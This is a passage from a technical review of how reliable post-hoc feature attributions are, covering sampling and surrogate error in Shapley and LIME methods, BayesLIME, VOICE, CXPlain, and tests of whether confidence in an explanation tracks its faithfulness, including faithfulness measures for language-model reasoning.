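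### Sampling error and surrogate error

Suppose a network outputs 2 if two patches of an image are both visible, and 0 otherwise. The first patch contributes 0 if we add it first and 2 if we add it second. Its Shapley value, the average over both orders, is therefore 1, with a standard deviation of 1 between orders. If we estimate the value from $n$ random orders, the standard error is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}},$$

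which is 0.1 for 100 orders and 0.01 for 10,000. The 95% interval shrinks from about 0.80–1.20 to 0.98–1.02. Two patches don't require sampling, of course, but 20 patches have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders.

Now run LIME on the same network, showing each patch with probability ½ and giving every altered copy equal weight. Write $z_i = 1$ if patch $i$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden. With enough copies, the surrogate settles on $-0.5 + z_1 + z_2$:

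| Visible patches | Network | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 1.5 |
| One | 0 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | −0.5 |

The standard error of each coefficient is again $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ copies, so 10,000 copies give 1 ± 0.02 (two standard errors). But the surrogate is still wrong by 0.5 on every copy, however many are drawn. Hiding the first patch lowers the output by 2 if the second is visible and by 0 if it is not, but never by 1, as the coefficient implies.

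LIME can also select the wrong features if it draws its copies from too wide an area. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* describes an experiment on synthetic data with eight features, where different features matter in different regions. Over 100 runs per point, LIME did not always select the features that mattered nearby. In one region, drawing the copies ten times closer to the point recovered much of the signal from the right features.

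Sampling error alone can be small by comparison. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports repeated runs of KernelSHAP and LIME on a fixed model. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME. As shares of the total attribution, LIME's scores moved about five times as much as KernelSHAP's.

### Confidence intervals for Shapley values

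KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by regression. It hides random subsets of the features, records the outputs, and fits a weighted linear model to them. The weights are chosen so that the coefficients equal the Shapley values when every subset is included. The original method came with no standard errors and no guidance on how many subsets to draw.

Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, provide both. Their method splits off several small independent runs of $m$ subsets, measures the variance of the estimates between them, and multiplies it by $m/n$ to get the variance for all $n$ subsets. If runs of 100 subsets have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error for 10,000 subsets is about 0.01. They suggest stopping when the largest standard error falls below a set fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. If we add an irrelevant patch with a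 score of 0 to the example above, the gap is 1, and this rule requires 10,000 orders.

They also draw subsets in pairs, so that each feature is visible in one member of the pair and hidden in the other. Across four datasets, this cut the number of samples needed by a factor of nine on average. The two-patch network shows why pairing can help. When each order is followed by its reverse, the first patch contributes 0 in one and 2 in the other, so a single pair averages exactly 1.

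Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, prove that this works whenever features interact at most two at a time. They also prove that KernelSHAP's estimates become normally distributed around the exact values, with a standard error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Covert and Lee had seen this rate in experiments but could not prove it for the original method. In a test with four features, the formula closely matched the variation over 1,000 repetitions, even with only 256 subsets per run, though this was an easy case because four features have only 14 subsets to draw from. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) bounds the error beyond this leading term and uses the bounds to derive sample sizes large enough to make that error negligible.

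Many users only want to know which feature matters most. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test whether the samples used to compute an explanation are enough to identify that feature. They explained a neural network's decisions on 30 applicants from German Credit. At the 5% level, they could not verify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the applicants. Across five datasets and 50 runs per input, the share of runs with a wrongly verified ranking never exceeded 4%, so the test stayed within its stated error rate.

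If two features have per-sample standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and their scores differ by $\Delta$, the number of samples needed for each is roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96}{\Delta}\right)^2 (s_1^2 + s_2^2).$$

If both standard deviations are 1, a gap of 0.1 requires about 770 samples and a gap of 0.01 about 77,000. Goldwasser and Hooker use this formula in an algorithm that concentrates its samples on comparisons with small gaps. When a comparison fails, the algorithm discards the samples for both features and draws new ones, because repeatedly testing the same growing sample would produce too many false positives.

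All these intervals assume a fixed rule for handling hidden features. The two-patch network behaves like the earlier example $x_1x_2$. If the baseline already contains the first patch, all the credit goes to the second, and the scores become 0 and 2. The interval 0.98–1.02 contains neither value, and drawing more samples would not change that. *Verified SHAP* (2026) computes bounds that are certain to contain a neural network's exact Shapley values. But those values still depend on the rule for hidden features, and the paper's experiments use different rules, such as replacing the features with zeros or with their training averages.

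*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) develops confidence intervals for the average size of a feature's SHAP values across a population. These values explain the true relationship between features and outcome rather than a particular network. Such an interval could help someone study what drives loan defaults, but it wouldn't help the bank check one refusal.

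### BayesLIME and BayesSHAP

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, estimate sampling error and surrogate error together. Their methods, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, turn the linear fit inside LIME and KernelSHAP into a Bayesian regression. For a perturbation $z$, the network's output is

$$y = \phi^\top z + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0,\ \frac{\sigma^2}{\pi(z)}\right),$$

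where $\phi$ holds the importance scores and $\pi(z)$ is the weight that LIME or KernelSHAP gives to the perturbation. Let $Z$ contain one perturbation per row, and let $\Pi$ be the diagonal matrix of their weights. For a given $\sigma^2$, the scores then have the distribution

$$\phi \sim \mathcal{N}(\hat\phi,\ \sigma^2 V), \qquad V = (Z^\top \Pi Z + I)^{-1}.$$

The centre $\hat\phi$ is the ordinary LIME or KernelSHAP estimate. The spread around it gives a *credible interval*, a range that contains the score with, say, 95% probability if the model's assumptions hold.

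The network always returns the same output for the same perturbation, so the error term $\varepsilon$ contains no noise, only surrogate error, which is the mismatch between the network and the linear model. In the two-patch example (with a constant term added to the regression), the interval for each score shrinks towards a point as we add perturbations, while $\sigma$ approaches 0.5. Slack and colleagues prove that the two quantities behave this way in general.

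They summarise surrogate error by the probability density of $\varepsilon$ at zero, where higher is better. Because this is a density rather than a probability, a user needs to know the scale of the output to interpret it. For a normal distribution with mean zero, it is about 0.8 when $\sigma$ is 0.5 and about 8 when $\sigma$ is 0.05.

#### How many more perturbations?

After a first batch of $S$ perturbations, the number still needed for a 95% interval is

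$$G = \frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/1.96)^2} - S,$$

where $s^2$ is the surrogate's weighted average squared error so far and $\bar\pi$ is the average weight. Slack and colleagues call $W$ the width of the interval, but in this formula it is the distance from the centre to either end. For the two-patch network, $s^2$ is 0.25 and every weight is 1. After 100 perturbations, an interval of ±0.02 needs 9,504 more.

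In a test on handwritten fours, the estimated number of perturbations needed ranged from 200 to 20,000, depending on the image and the precision requested, and the intervals were about as wide as intended. A fixed default is therefore wasteful for some images and far too small for others.

#### What the intervals were tested against

To check calibration, Slack and colleagues computed intervals from 100 perturbations and counted how often they contained the "true" importance, with a target of 95%. They defined the "true" importance as the score that the same kind of linear fit gives with 10,000 perturbations.

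| Data | BayesLIME | BayesSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (predicting whether defendants are rearrested) | 95.5% | 87.9% |
| German Credit | 96.9% | 89.6% |
| ImageNet, four classes | 91.4–94.8% | 89.2–94.6% |
| Handwritten digits, seven classes | 95.2–97.2% | 90.1–98.4% |

BayesLIME's coverage is close to the target nearly everywhere, but BayesSHAP's intervals miss more than twice as often as they should on the two tabular datasets. These results depend on a prior that assumes almost nothing about the surrogate error. With a strong prior that the error was tiny, BayesLIME's coverage on one digit fell to 72.2%.

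Good coverage here means that a short run predicts the result of a run a hundred times longer. An interval for the two-patch network could pass this test, since the long run would also give a score of about 1. Slack and colleagues did use an independent answer in one smaller experiment. They built a function of two variables with different known coefficients in each quadrant, and found that narrower intervals went with scores closer to those coefficients. This supports using the width as a rough guide to error, but they didn't report how often the intervals contained the known coefficients.

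#### Are the explanations more stable?

BayesLIME can select perturbations by *focused sampling*, which favours perturbations where the surrogate's predictions are most uncertain. On photographs of French bulldogs, focused sampling produced stable explanations within a few hundred queries to the network, compared with over 1,000 for random sampling.

Slack and colleagues also measured how much an explanation can change when the input changes slightly. By this measure, their methods were on average 53% more stable than LIME and KernelSHAP, although BayesSHAP was not significantly more stable on German Credit. The improvement probably comes from focused sampling. Adding intervals can't explain it, because each interval is centred on the ordinary LIME or KernelSHAP score for the same perturbations.

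Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, repeated each explanation on an unchanged input and used the Jaccard index to measure the overlap between the top five features. They also introduced EAGLE, which uses the same Bayesian regression but prioritizes perturbations that are informative and close to the input.

| Data | LIME | BayesLIME | EAGLE |
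|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.802 |
| German Credit | 0.645 | 0.631 | 0.775 |
| Adult income | 0.669 | 0.674 | 0.822 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.733 | 0.765 | 0.861 |
| ImageNet | 0.704 | 0.755 | 0.825 |

BayesLIME barely differed from LIME on the tabular data and was slightly better on images. EAGLE was clearly more repeatable and needed 22% to 38% fewer queries than BayesLIME to reduce the scores' uncertainty by the same amount.

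But choosing perturbations carefully takes time. With 500 perturbations on COMPAS, LIME took 0.11 seconds, EAGLE 8.2 and BayesLIME 14.6. At that rate, LIME could process roughly 40,000 random perturbations in the time EAGLE takes to choose 500. With a model this fast, drawing more random perturbations is probably the better way to reduce sampling error. Choosing them carefully makes more sense when each query is slow or costs money.

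Slack and colleagues also asked 31 people to identify digits after hiding the features that an explanation ranked highest. People misidentified 30.7% of images when the explanation had been selected using BayesLIME's error term, and 25.7% when it had been selected using LIME's usual measure of fit. Hiding the same features from the network would have tested whether it relied on them.

### Comparing the prediction with other classes

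GradCAM involves no random sampling, so repeating it on the same image and network gives the same map. Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024), in *VOICE*, obtain a spread by changing the question. An ordinary map shows why the network predicted class $P$. A *contrastive* map shows why it predicted $P$ rather than another class $Q$. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the network and note its prediction $P$.
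2. List the classes with a probability above a small threshold, 0.00001 in their experiments.
3. For each listed class $Q$, compute a map by sending back the gradient of a loss between $P$ and $Q$, instead of the gradient of $P$'s score.
4. Compute the variance of these maps at each pixel, and rescale the result.

In an invented example, a network recognises a bull mastiff, and the alternatives are a boxer, a Great Dane and a cat. The dog's snout scores 0.1 against the boxer, 0.5 against the Great Dane and 0.9 against the cat, while its body scores 0.5 against all three. The variance is 0.11 at the snout and 0 at the body. We know all six scores exactly, and the variance is high at the snout because the snout separates a mastiff from a cat much better than from a boxer.

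#### Wrong predictions and corrupted images

Prabhushankar and AlRegib tested VOICE on 500 ImageNet photographs with six networks and four explainers. They again used the Jaccard index, this time to measure how much the uncertain region overlapped with the region that the explanation highlighted. They reason that a large overlap means the network's uncertainty concerns the same features it is using.

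| Network and explainer | Overlap, correct predictions | Overlap, wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, GradCAM | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| DenseNet-169, GradCAM | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| SqueezeNet, GradCAM | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Swin transformer, GradCAM | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Swin transformer, GradCAM++ | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The overlap was higher for wrong predictions in 22 of the 24 combinations. Both exceptions involved Swin, a vision transformer. The exception for GradCAM++, a variant of GradCAM, disappeared when the cut-off defining the two regions rose from 0.1 to 0.4 or more. Prabhushankar and AlRegib blame the enlargement of a coarse 7 × 7 map, which creates false overlaps at low cut-offs. A second measure, the mean of the uncertainty map divided by its standard deviation across pixels, was higher for wrong predictions in all 24 combinations.

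These are group averages, so they don't show how often the overlap would identify a single mistake. The typical values also differ between networks. SqueezeNet's overlap for correct predictions is well above VGG16's for wrong ones, so any alarm threshold would have to be set separately for each network.

Next they used CIFAR-10C, a set of small photographs with 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. For blur and changes in contrast, both measures followed a similar pattern to the log-likelihood, which measures how much probability the network gives the correct class. They diverged most for JPEG compression at the third and fourth levels. Unlike the log-likelihood, VOICE doesn't need the correct label, so it can be used on new images.

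One example suggests that uncertainty might also help detect adversarial attacks. Small adversarial changes to a photograph of a dog and a cat switched VGG16's prediction from bull mastiff to boxer. GradCAM still highlighted the dog, but the uncertain region moved to the cat's face. The overlap measure would not have detected this, and Prabhushankar and AlRegib leave a better measure to future work.

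#### Uncertainty of the explanation or of the prediction?

Prabhushankar and AlRegib describe their map as the predictive uncertainty of an explanation. They start from a standard formula that splits the variance of a network's output $y$ in two:

$$\text{Var}(y) = \text{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[y \mid S]\bigr) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{Var}(y \mid S)\bigr],$$

where $S$ is the part of the image that the explanation keeps. The second term is the variance that remains once we know $S$, and VOICE is meant to capture it. But they give no proof that the variance between contrastive maps estimates this term. The formula concerns changes in the output when the image changes, whereas VOICE keeps the image fixed and changes the class.

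The form of the loss also supports the prediction. If $Q$ is the target label in the loss, the gradient with respect to the class scores is $p - e_Q$, where $p$ contains the network's probabilities and $e_Q$ is 1 for class $Q$ and 0 for the others. Because $p$ is the same for every $Q$, it drops out of the variance when plain gradients are used, and the variance depends only on how the evidence differs between the listed classes. This cancellation is only approximate for GradCAM because it removes negative values from its maps.

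The network's probabilities also determine which classes enter the calculation. Less confident predictions usually have more classes above the threshold, and wrong predictions tend to be less confident. This may partly explain why VOICE detects mistakes. Comparing it with the network's probabilities alone would show how much the maps add.

VOICE is therefore better evidence about the prediction than about the explanation. It can show which parts of an image distinguish some alternatives better than others, and a large overlap is a reason to check the label. VOICE doesn't test whether the network used the pixels that GradCAM highlighted.

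### Reading an interval for one network

Suppose the bank's explainer gives the loan amount a score of 0.12, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.14, and savings a score of 0.11, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.14. If the intervals are well calibrated, a much longer run with the same settings would probably give the loan amount a score between 0.10 and 0.14. Either feature could still have the higher score, so the bank shouldn't call the loan amount the main reason until it has drawn more samples.

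The interval doesn't imply that the network's output would change by 0.12 if the applicant asked for a smaller loan. The bank can test that by changing the loan amount and running the network again. With LIME, it can also check the surrogate by comparing its outputs with the network's on perturbations that the fit didn't use. With either explainer, it can repeat the calculation with other reasonable baselines and report the range of scores.

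The interval also does not cover what a retrained network would do or what causes defaults, which conformal explanation intervals target. If the bank could compute the exact Shapley value, the interval would have zero width, but the choice of baseline would matter just as much.

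## Does confidence in an explanation track its faithfulness?

A small spread among attribution maps is reassuring only if explanations with a small spread are usually faithful. Researchers have measured the spread far more often than they have checked it against faithfulness, and the checks differ so much in design that their results are hard to combine.

### What a test needs

A test needs two numbers for every explanation. One is a confidence score, for instance one based on the spread across ten networks. The other is a faithfulness score from a separate procedure, such as a deletion test on the network being explained. In this invented example, higher is better in both columns:

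| Explanation | Confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| E | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| F | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The rank correlation between confidence and faithfulness is 0.83. A more practical measure is how much average faithfulness rises when the less confident half of the explanations is discarded. It rises from 0.50 to 0.60. Selecting by the faithfulness scores themselves would raise it to 0.62, so this confidence score achieves most of the possible gain.

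A calibration curve requires confidence to be expressed as a probability. If a method gives each of 100 pixels a 90% chance of being among the ten most important in its image, about 90 of them should be. A standard deviation has to be converted into an interval before it can be checked this way. BayesLIME's intervals mostly passed a check of this kind, but the check compared them with a longer run of the same explainer.

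The confidence and faithfulness scores must not be computed from the same quantities. If both depend on the size of the attributions, for instance, they can correlate even when the confidence score carries no information about errors. The evaluation should also use new inputs, because a confidence threshold looks better than it is when researchers tune and test it on the same explanations.

Finally, the answer can depend on whether a test compares methods, maps or features within a map. Suppose integrated gradients produces maps with an average stability of 0.9 and an average faithfulness of 0.6, while raw gradients score 0.5 and 0.4. The more stable method is also more faithful, which helps a developer choose between them. But among the integrated-gradients maps, the more stable ones may be no more faithful than the rest, in which case a doctor looking at one scan can't judge the map's faithfulness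 from its stability. Averages over datasets or groups of patients have the same limitation. Other studies compare features within one map, which can show which parts of a map to trust but not which maps.

### CXPlain

Schwab and Karlen (2019), in *CXPlain*, tested an explainer that is itself a neural network. To make its training data, they mask one feature at a time and record how much the explained network's error rises. If the error is $\varepsilon$ with the full input and $\varepsilon_{-i}$ without feature $i$, that feature's share is

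$$\omega_i = \frac{\varepsilon_{-i}-\varepsilon}{\sum_j (\varepsilon_{-j}-\varepsilon)}.$$

Suppose the explained network's error is 0.1 on a full image with three patches. Masking the first patch raises the error to 0.7, masking the second raises it to 0.3, and masking the third changes nothing. The increases are 0.6, 0.2 and 0, so the patches' shares of the total increase are 75%, 25% and 0%. The explainer learns to predict these shares from the image alone. For each training example, measuring the shares takes one run of the explained network on the full image and one more per feature. Once the explainer is trained, each new explanation takes a single pass and needs no label.

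The error compares the network's output with the true label, so the shares measure how much a feature helps the network predict correctly. For a very accurate network, this is nearly the same as how much the feature supports the predicted class.

Schwab and Karlen estimate uncertainty with a *bootstrap ensemble*, in which each explainer is trained on a different random sample of the training data, drawn with replacement. They use the median of the explainers' scores as the attribution and the distance from the 5th to the 95th percentile as its uncertainty. The network being explained stays fixed.

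#### Interval width and rank error

Schwab and Karlen explained a network that distinguished eights from threes in MNIST with 99.85% accuracy. They divided each image into 196 blocks of 2 × 2 pixels. For 100 unseen images, they ranked the blocks by how far masking each one lowered the network's log-odds, and compared this ranking with the explainer's. A block ranked 2nd by masking and 9th by the explainer has a rank error of 7. They then correlated rank error with interval width.

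Even an ensemble of five explainers produced intervals whose widths correlated with the errors significantly better than random numbers did. Increasing the ensemble to 100 explainers significantly strengthened the correlation. Schwab and Karlen call the correlation strong, but a significance test shows only that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The test covers only the top 2.5% of blocks by true effect, or about five blocks per image. A correlation between five pairs of unrelated numbers is typically about 0.5 away from zero, so no single image is informative on its own. The restriction also excludes cases where the explainer mistakenly highlights a block that has no effect when masked.

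All the uncertainty results come from MNIST. Schwab and Karlen also explained photographs of gorillas and zebras, and short Twitter messages, but examined only the attributions for these. They mention Monte Carlo dropout as an alternative to the bootstrap but don't test it.

#### One definition of the right answer

The ground truth in this test is the effect of masking one block at a time, which is closely related to what the explainer learned to predict. The correlation therefore shows that the intervals can indicate where the explainer approximates masking poorly, but not that masking gives the right answer.

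In the earlier photograph of two equally recognisable cats, a network might predict "cat" with the same confidence as long as at least one is visible. Masking either cat alone would then not increase the error. Every member of a bootstrap ensemble could assign zero importance to both cats, and the ensemble's rank error would be zero. Masking both cats together would show that the network relies on them.

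### Discarding doubtful explanations

Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024), in *Selective Explanations*, come closest to the design in the invented example, because they score each explanation as a whole and then discard the doubtful ones. Their explainer estimates Shapley values in one pass. They train it 20 times with different random seeds, compute the variance of each feature's score across the 20 versions, and average over the features. They call the result *deep uncertainty*. As an alternative, they train another network to predict the explanation's error directly.

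The error is the mean squared difference between the fast explanation and Shapley values computed with many more runs of the explained model. The table gives the average error on test data for all explanations and the upper limit that Monteiro Paes and colleagues report for the half with the lowest uncertainty.

| Dataset and task | All explanations | More certain half |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (high or low income) | 0.014 | 0.003 |
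| News (whether many people share an article) | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| Yelp (positive or negative review) | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Toxigen (toxic or harmless text) | 0.032 | 0.007 |

The error fell by almost 80% for Adult and Toxigen, by about a third for Yelp, and by about a fifth for News. On the two text datasets, the network trained to predict errors did almost as well as sorting the explanations by their actual errors.

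Part of the gain may come from the size of the scores. Suppose the correct scores are 0.4 and 0.2 and the explainer gives 0.5 and 0.1, so each has a squared error of 0.01. If every number were ten times smaller, the relative error would be the same, but the squared error would be 0.0001. The variance between explainers would probably also shrink. Selecting the more certain half of the inputs could then mean selecting those with small attributions.

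Scale alone is unlikely to account for the link between uncertainty and error. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also replaced the most uncertain 20% of explanations with more careful estimates. Across the datasets, this raised the rank correlation with the reference scores among the worst explanations, and rank correlation does not depend on scale.

They also ran a deletion test on the text models, removing the highest-scoring words and measuring how far accuracy fell. For Yelp, replacing the most uncertain 60% of explanations brought the results close to those of the carefully computed Shapley values. But replacing a random 60% would also have helped, and without that comparison we can't tell how much the uncertainty score contributed. They also didn't test low- and high-uncertainty explanations separately, which would have shown directly whether confidence tracks faithfulness.

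### Retrained models and uncertain inputs

CXPlain and *Selective Explanations* retrain only the explainer. In *Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations*, Shaikhina, Bhatt and colleagues retrained the model being explained, changing both its random start and its subset of training data. They used tree models and neural networks on three tabular datasets.

They called an input uncertain if the models' predictions for it varied unusually widely, or if the average prediction was unusually close to an even split between the classes. They then compared the explanations of uncertain inputs with those of other inputs. *Monotonicity* measures how steadily performance improves as features are added back in order of importance, much like an insertion test. *Faithfulness* is the correlation between each feature's attribution and the change in the prediction when that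 feature is hidden. The table gives the results for Adult, with ordinary inputs before the arrow and uncertain ones after it.

| Explainer | Variance of attributions | Monotonicity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 5.5 times higher | 0.88 → 0.85 | 0.00 → −0.01 |
| TreeSHAP | 5.4 times higher | 0.88 → 0.85 | 0.00 → −0.01 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.3 times higher | 0.89 → 0.82 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
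| Integrated gradients | 2.3 times higher | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| SmoothGrad | about the same | 0.92 → 0.92 | 0.00 → −0.02 |

SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of the input. The first three explainers ran on tree models and the last two on neural networks.

The variance results support using predictive uncertainty as a warning that attributions may change after retraining. The evidence that it also signals less faithful explanations is much weaker. Shaikhina and colleagues conclude that explanations of uncertain inputs are less faithful, and some of the differences are statistically significant. But the differences on Adult are no larger than 0.02, while faithfulness scores within each group have standard deviations of 0.10 to 0.24. The largest drop on any dataset was for integrated gradients on COMPAS, from 0.00 to −0.11. On the same data, SmoothGrad's score rose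 from 0.00 to 0.05.

Average faithfulness is about zero even for ordinary inputs, which is a more basic problem. Adult has 12 features, and a correlation between 12 pairs of unrelated numbers has a standard deviation of about 0.30, so the reported scores look much like chance. It would be surprising if exact Shapley values were unrelated to the effect of hiding a feature, so something probably went wrong in the measurement. A faithfulness score that can't distinguish Shapley values from random numbers can't be used to test whether uncertainty matters. The small drops in monotonicity are better evidence, but they appear only for the tree models in the table.

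Shaikhina and colleagues also tested how many models the variance estimate needs. The estimate changed little beyond about 60 models, several times the size of most deep ensembles, and the size of the training subsets mattered more than the number of models.

### Tests with known answers

Synthetic data seem to avoid the problem of imperfect faithfulness measures, because researchers decide which features determine the label. For example, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) describes a dataset of filled or empty circles, squares and triangles placed on crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The shapes vary randomly in colour, size, angle and position, so the background should be useless for classification, and the correct map should highlight the shape.

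Even so, we know only what the network *should* use, as with the synthetic spikes in the ensemble study of clinical time series. *AttributionLab* (2023) notes that with any synthetic dataset, a trained network may not use the features that generated the labels, so it uses synthetic models as well as synthetic data. If we set a network's weights by hand, we can read off which features it uses. But a hand-built network has no training runs to vary, so an ensemble would have to come from deliberate changes to its design.

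*Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods* (2023) compares LIME, KernelSHAP, BayesLIME and CXPlain on diabetes records and on synthetic data with labels from known functions. Its five uncertainty measures, including the standard deviation and the overlap between the top eight features, all compare repeated runs with one another and don't use the known functions to check the explanations. They can identify the paper's "stable instances", but a stable instance may still have the wrong explanation.

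#### Faults in voltage signals

The closest recent test involving dropout and deep ensembles is in Chen, Yu and Muttaqi's *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026). They explain a network that recognises 15 kinds of voltage disturbance in a power grid, such as a sag (a temporary drop) or an oscillatory transient (a short burst of ringing). They generate most of the signals by computer, so they know where each disturbance begins and ends.

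One study samples networks from a Laplace approximation around the trained network. For each sampled network, it blanks out one cycle of the voltage signal at a time and maps how much the class probability falls. One signal contains both a sag (a brief drop in voltage) and flicker (a repeated rise and fall). Three sampled networks all classify this signal correctly, but their maps differ in whether they highlight the sag, the flicker or both.

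Low-percentile maps located sags and oscillatory transients significantly better. For these faults, agreement between networks points to the right part of the signal, much as it did for the MNIST digits on photographs. Results for other disturbances depended on the type. The maps also varied more when Chen and colleagues added noise or switched from synthetic signals to recordings from a real grid.

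Chen and colleagues evaluated Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles under the same protocol, and measured faithfulness as well as location. But a better average map for sags doesn't show that the individual sags with the least variation have the most faithful maps. They themselves present the variation as descriptive information about reliability.

Schiller also uses eight metrics to test the variance of attributions from deep ensembles, dropout and DropConnect, but treats this variance as an explanation of *predictive uncertainty*, not as a measure of confidence in an explanation.

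### Explanations written by language models

A language model can generate both an explanation of its answer and a confidence score for that explanation. Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, found that these scores were nearly useless with models of that time. The scores averaged 94.46% across five datasets and were almost always 100% on individual questions.

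In one example, a model is told that Jake has 17 peaches, 11 fewer than Steven, and is asked how many Steven has. It correctly answers 28. When asked which words mattered, it assigns 60% of the importance to "peaches" and 20% to each name, and reports 100% confidence. That leaves no importance for "17", "11" and "fewer", which are all needed to solve the problem.

Tanneru and colleagues then measured consistency instead. They asked each question in ten paraphrased forms, or sampled five answers with the model's randomness turned up, and compared the new explanations with the original. When they averaged the results by dataset, datasets with more consistent explanations generally had more faithful ones. This held for lists of important words and, on four of the five datasets, for *chain-of-thought* explanations, in which the model writes out its reasoning step by step.

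Five averages are very little evidence about single explanations, especially since the datasets range from arithmetic to sports trivia. The two scores for important words also measure partly the same thing. To test faithfulness, Tanneru and colleagues replaced the important words with synonyms and checked whether the new explanation listed the synonyms in the same positions. Replacing a word with a synonym is a kind of paraphrase, and they computed consistency with the same ranking measure. An explanation that changes little under paraphrasing will therefore tend to pass the faithfulness test whether or not the model relied on the listed words.

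Their test for chain-of-thought is more independent. They cut the reasoning short and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. If the model gives the same answer after only the first step, it probably didn't need the rest.

#### Answer entropy and unfaithful reasoning

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measure individual responses from five newer models on two mathematics datasets and one of multi-step factual questions. A separate language model first marks which earlier steps each step logically needs. Liu and colleagues then measure how strongly the model's own probabilities depend on those steps, and how much they depend on the rest of the reasoning. If the needed steps account for 0.9 bits of information about the answer and the other steps add 0.1 bits, the answer's unfaithfulness is

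$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.9} = 10\%.$$

They tested the measure by giving a model its own earlier answer, endorsed by an "expert", and telling it not to mention this hint. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the answer's unfaithfulness rose from 3.1% to 5.0%. The unfaithfulness of the whole response did not rise, which is expected because the hint concerns only the answer.

Liu and colleagues found that answers with higher entropy were consistently less faithful, with rank correlations between entropy and unfaithfulness of 0.33 to 0.80 across models and datasets. But the answer's entropy had no clear link to the unfaithfulness of the response as a whole, with correlations of only 0.04 to 0.15 for the largest model. For intermediate steps, the correlation between a step's entropy and its own unfaithfulness weakened further from the answer and sometimes became negative.

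Entropy measures uncertainty about the answer, so this correlation is evidence about predictive uncertainty rather than confidence in an explanation. Part of it may also come from how the two quantities are defined. The unfaithful part depends on the difference between the model's probabilities for the answer with and without the extra steps. When the model is almost certain of the same answer either way, both that difference and the entropy are close to zero.

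### How much of the evidence concerns single explanations?

*Selective Explanations* is the only one of these studies that scores whole explanations on new inputs and measures the gain from discarding the uncertain ones, but it measures error as the distance from a set of Shapley values. CXPlain uses new images but compares blocks within them. Liu and colleagues score single responses, but by the uncertainty of the answer rather than of the explanation. Zhu and colleagues correlated uncertainty with the stability of explanations input by input, not with their faithfulness. The rest compare groups of inputs, types of signal or whole datasets.

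There seems to be no published study that takes attribution maps from Monte Carlo dropout or a deep ensemble, runs a deletion test for each new image, and reports how well the spread predicts the result. The experiment would not be difficult. If spread and faithfulness were unrelated, their rank correlation over $n$ images would have a standard deviation of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}},$$

or 0.03 for 1,000 images, so even a correlation of 0.1 would stand out. With 100 deletion steps per image, the test would take about 100,000 runs of the network, which is a small computation for an ordinary image classifier.

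### When faithfulness measures disagree

The result of such an experiment could depend on the faithfulness measure. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) rewrites eight published measures in a common form and finds three broad kinds. The first kind tests whether the attributions predict how the output changes. The second tests whether the output drops a lot when the important features are removed, and the third tests whether it drops only a little when they are kept.

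Their worked example uses a model with four features and an output of 20 when all are present. Removing features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The features also interact strongly. The output is 1 with only features 1 and 2 present, 7 with only 2 and 3, 6 with only 3 and 4, and 5 with only 1 and 4. The table compares three attribution maps for this model. *Infidelity* is the average squared difference between a feature's score and the drop in output caused by removing it.

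| Map | Infidelity (lower is better) | Drop when only the top two features remain (lower is better) | Drop when the top two features are removed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different map scores best on each measure. The first map exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but its top two features contribute almost nothing without the others.

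Suppose that a confidence score gives the three maps 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Its rank correlation with faithfulness is 1 if we measure faithfulness by infidelity, −0.5 if we keep the top two features, and −1 if we remove them. The maps were built to disagree, so this case is extreme, but it shows why a result for one measure may not hold for another. CXPlain's rank error, for example, is based on masking one block at a time, so the first map would do best on it.

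Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures disagree because they test different claims, not because of measurement error. We can read a map as a prediction of what happens when each feature changes, or as a list of the features that the output depends on, and the map may be correct under one reading and wrong under the other. Which claim to test depends on how people will use the explanation.

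The main example is the notice a US lender must send when it refuses credit, stating the principal reasons. Under official guidance, the reasons must describe factors the lender actually scored, and the notice must include every principal reason. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with Shapley values that compare the applicant with an approved reference profile.

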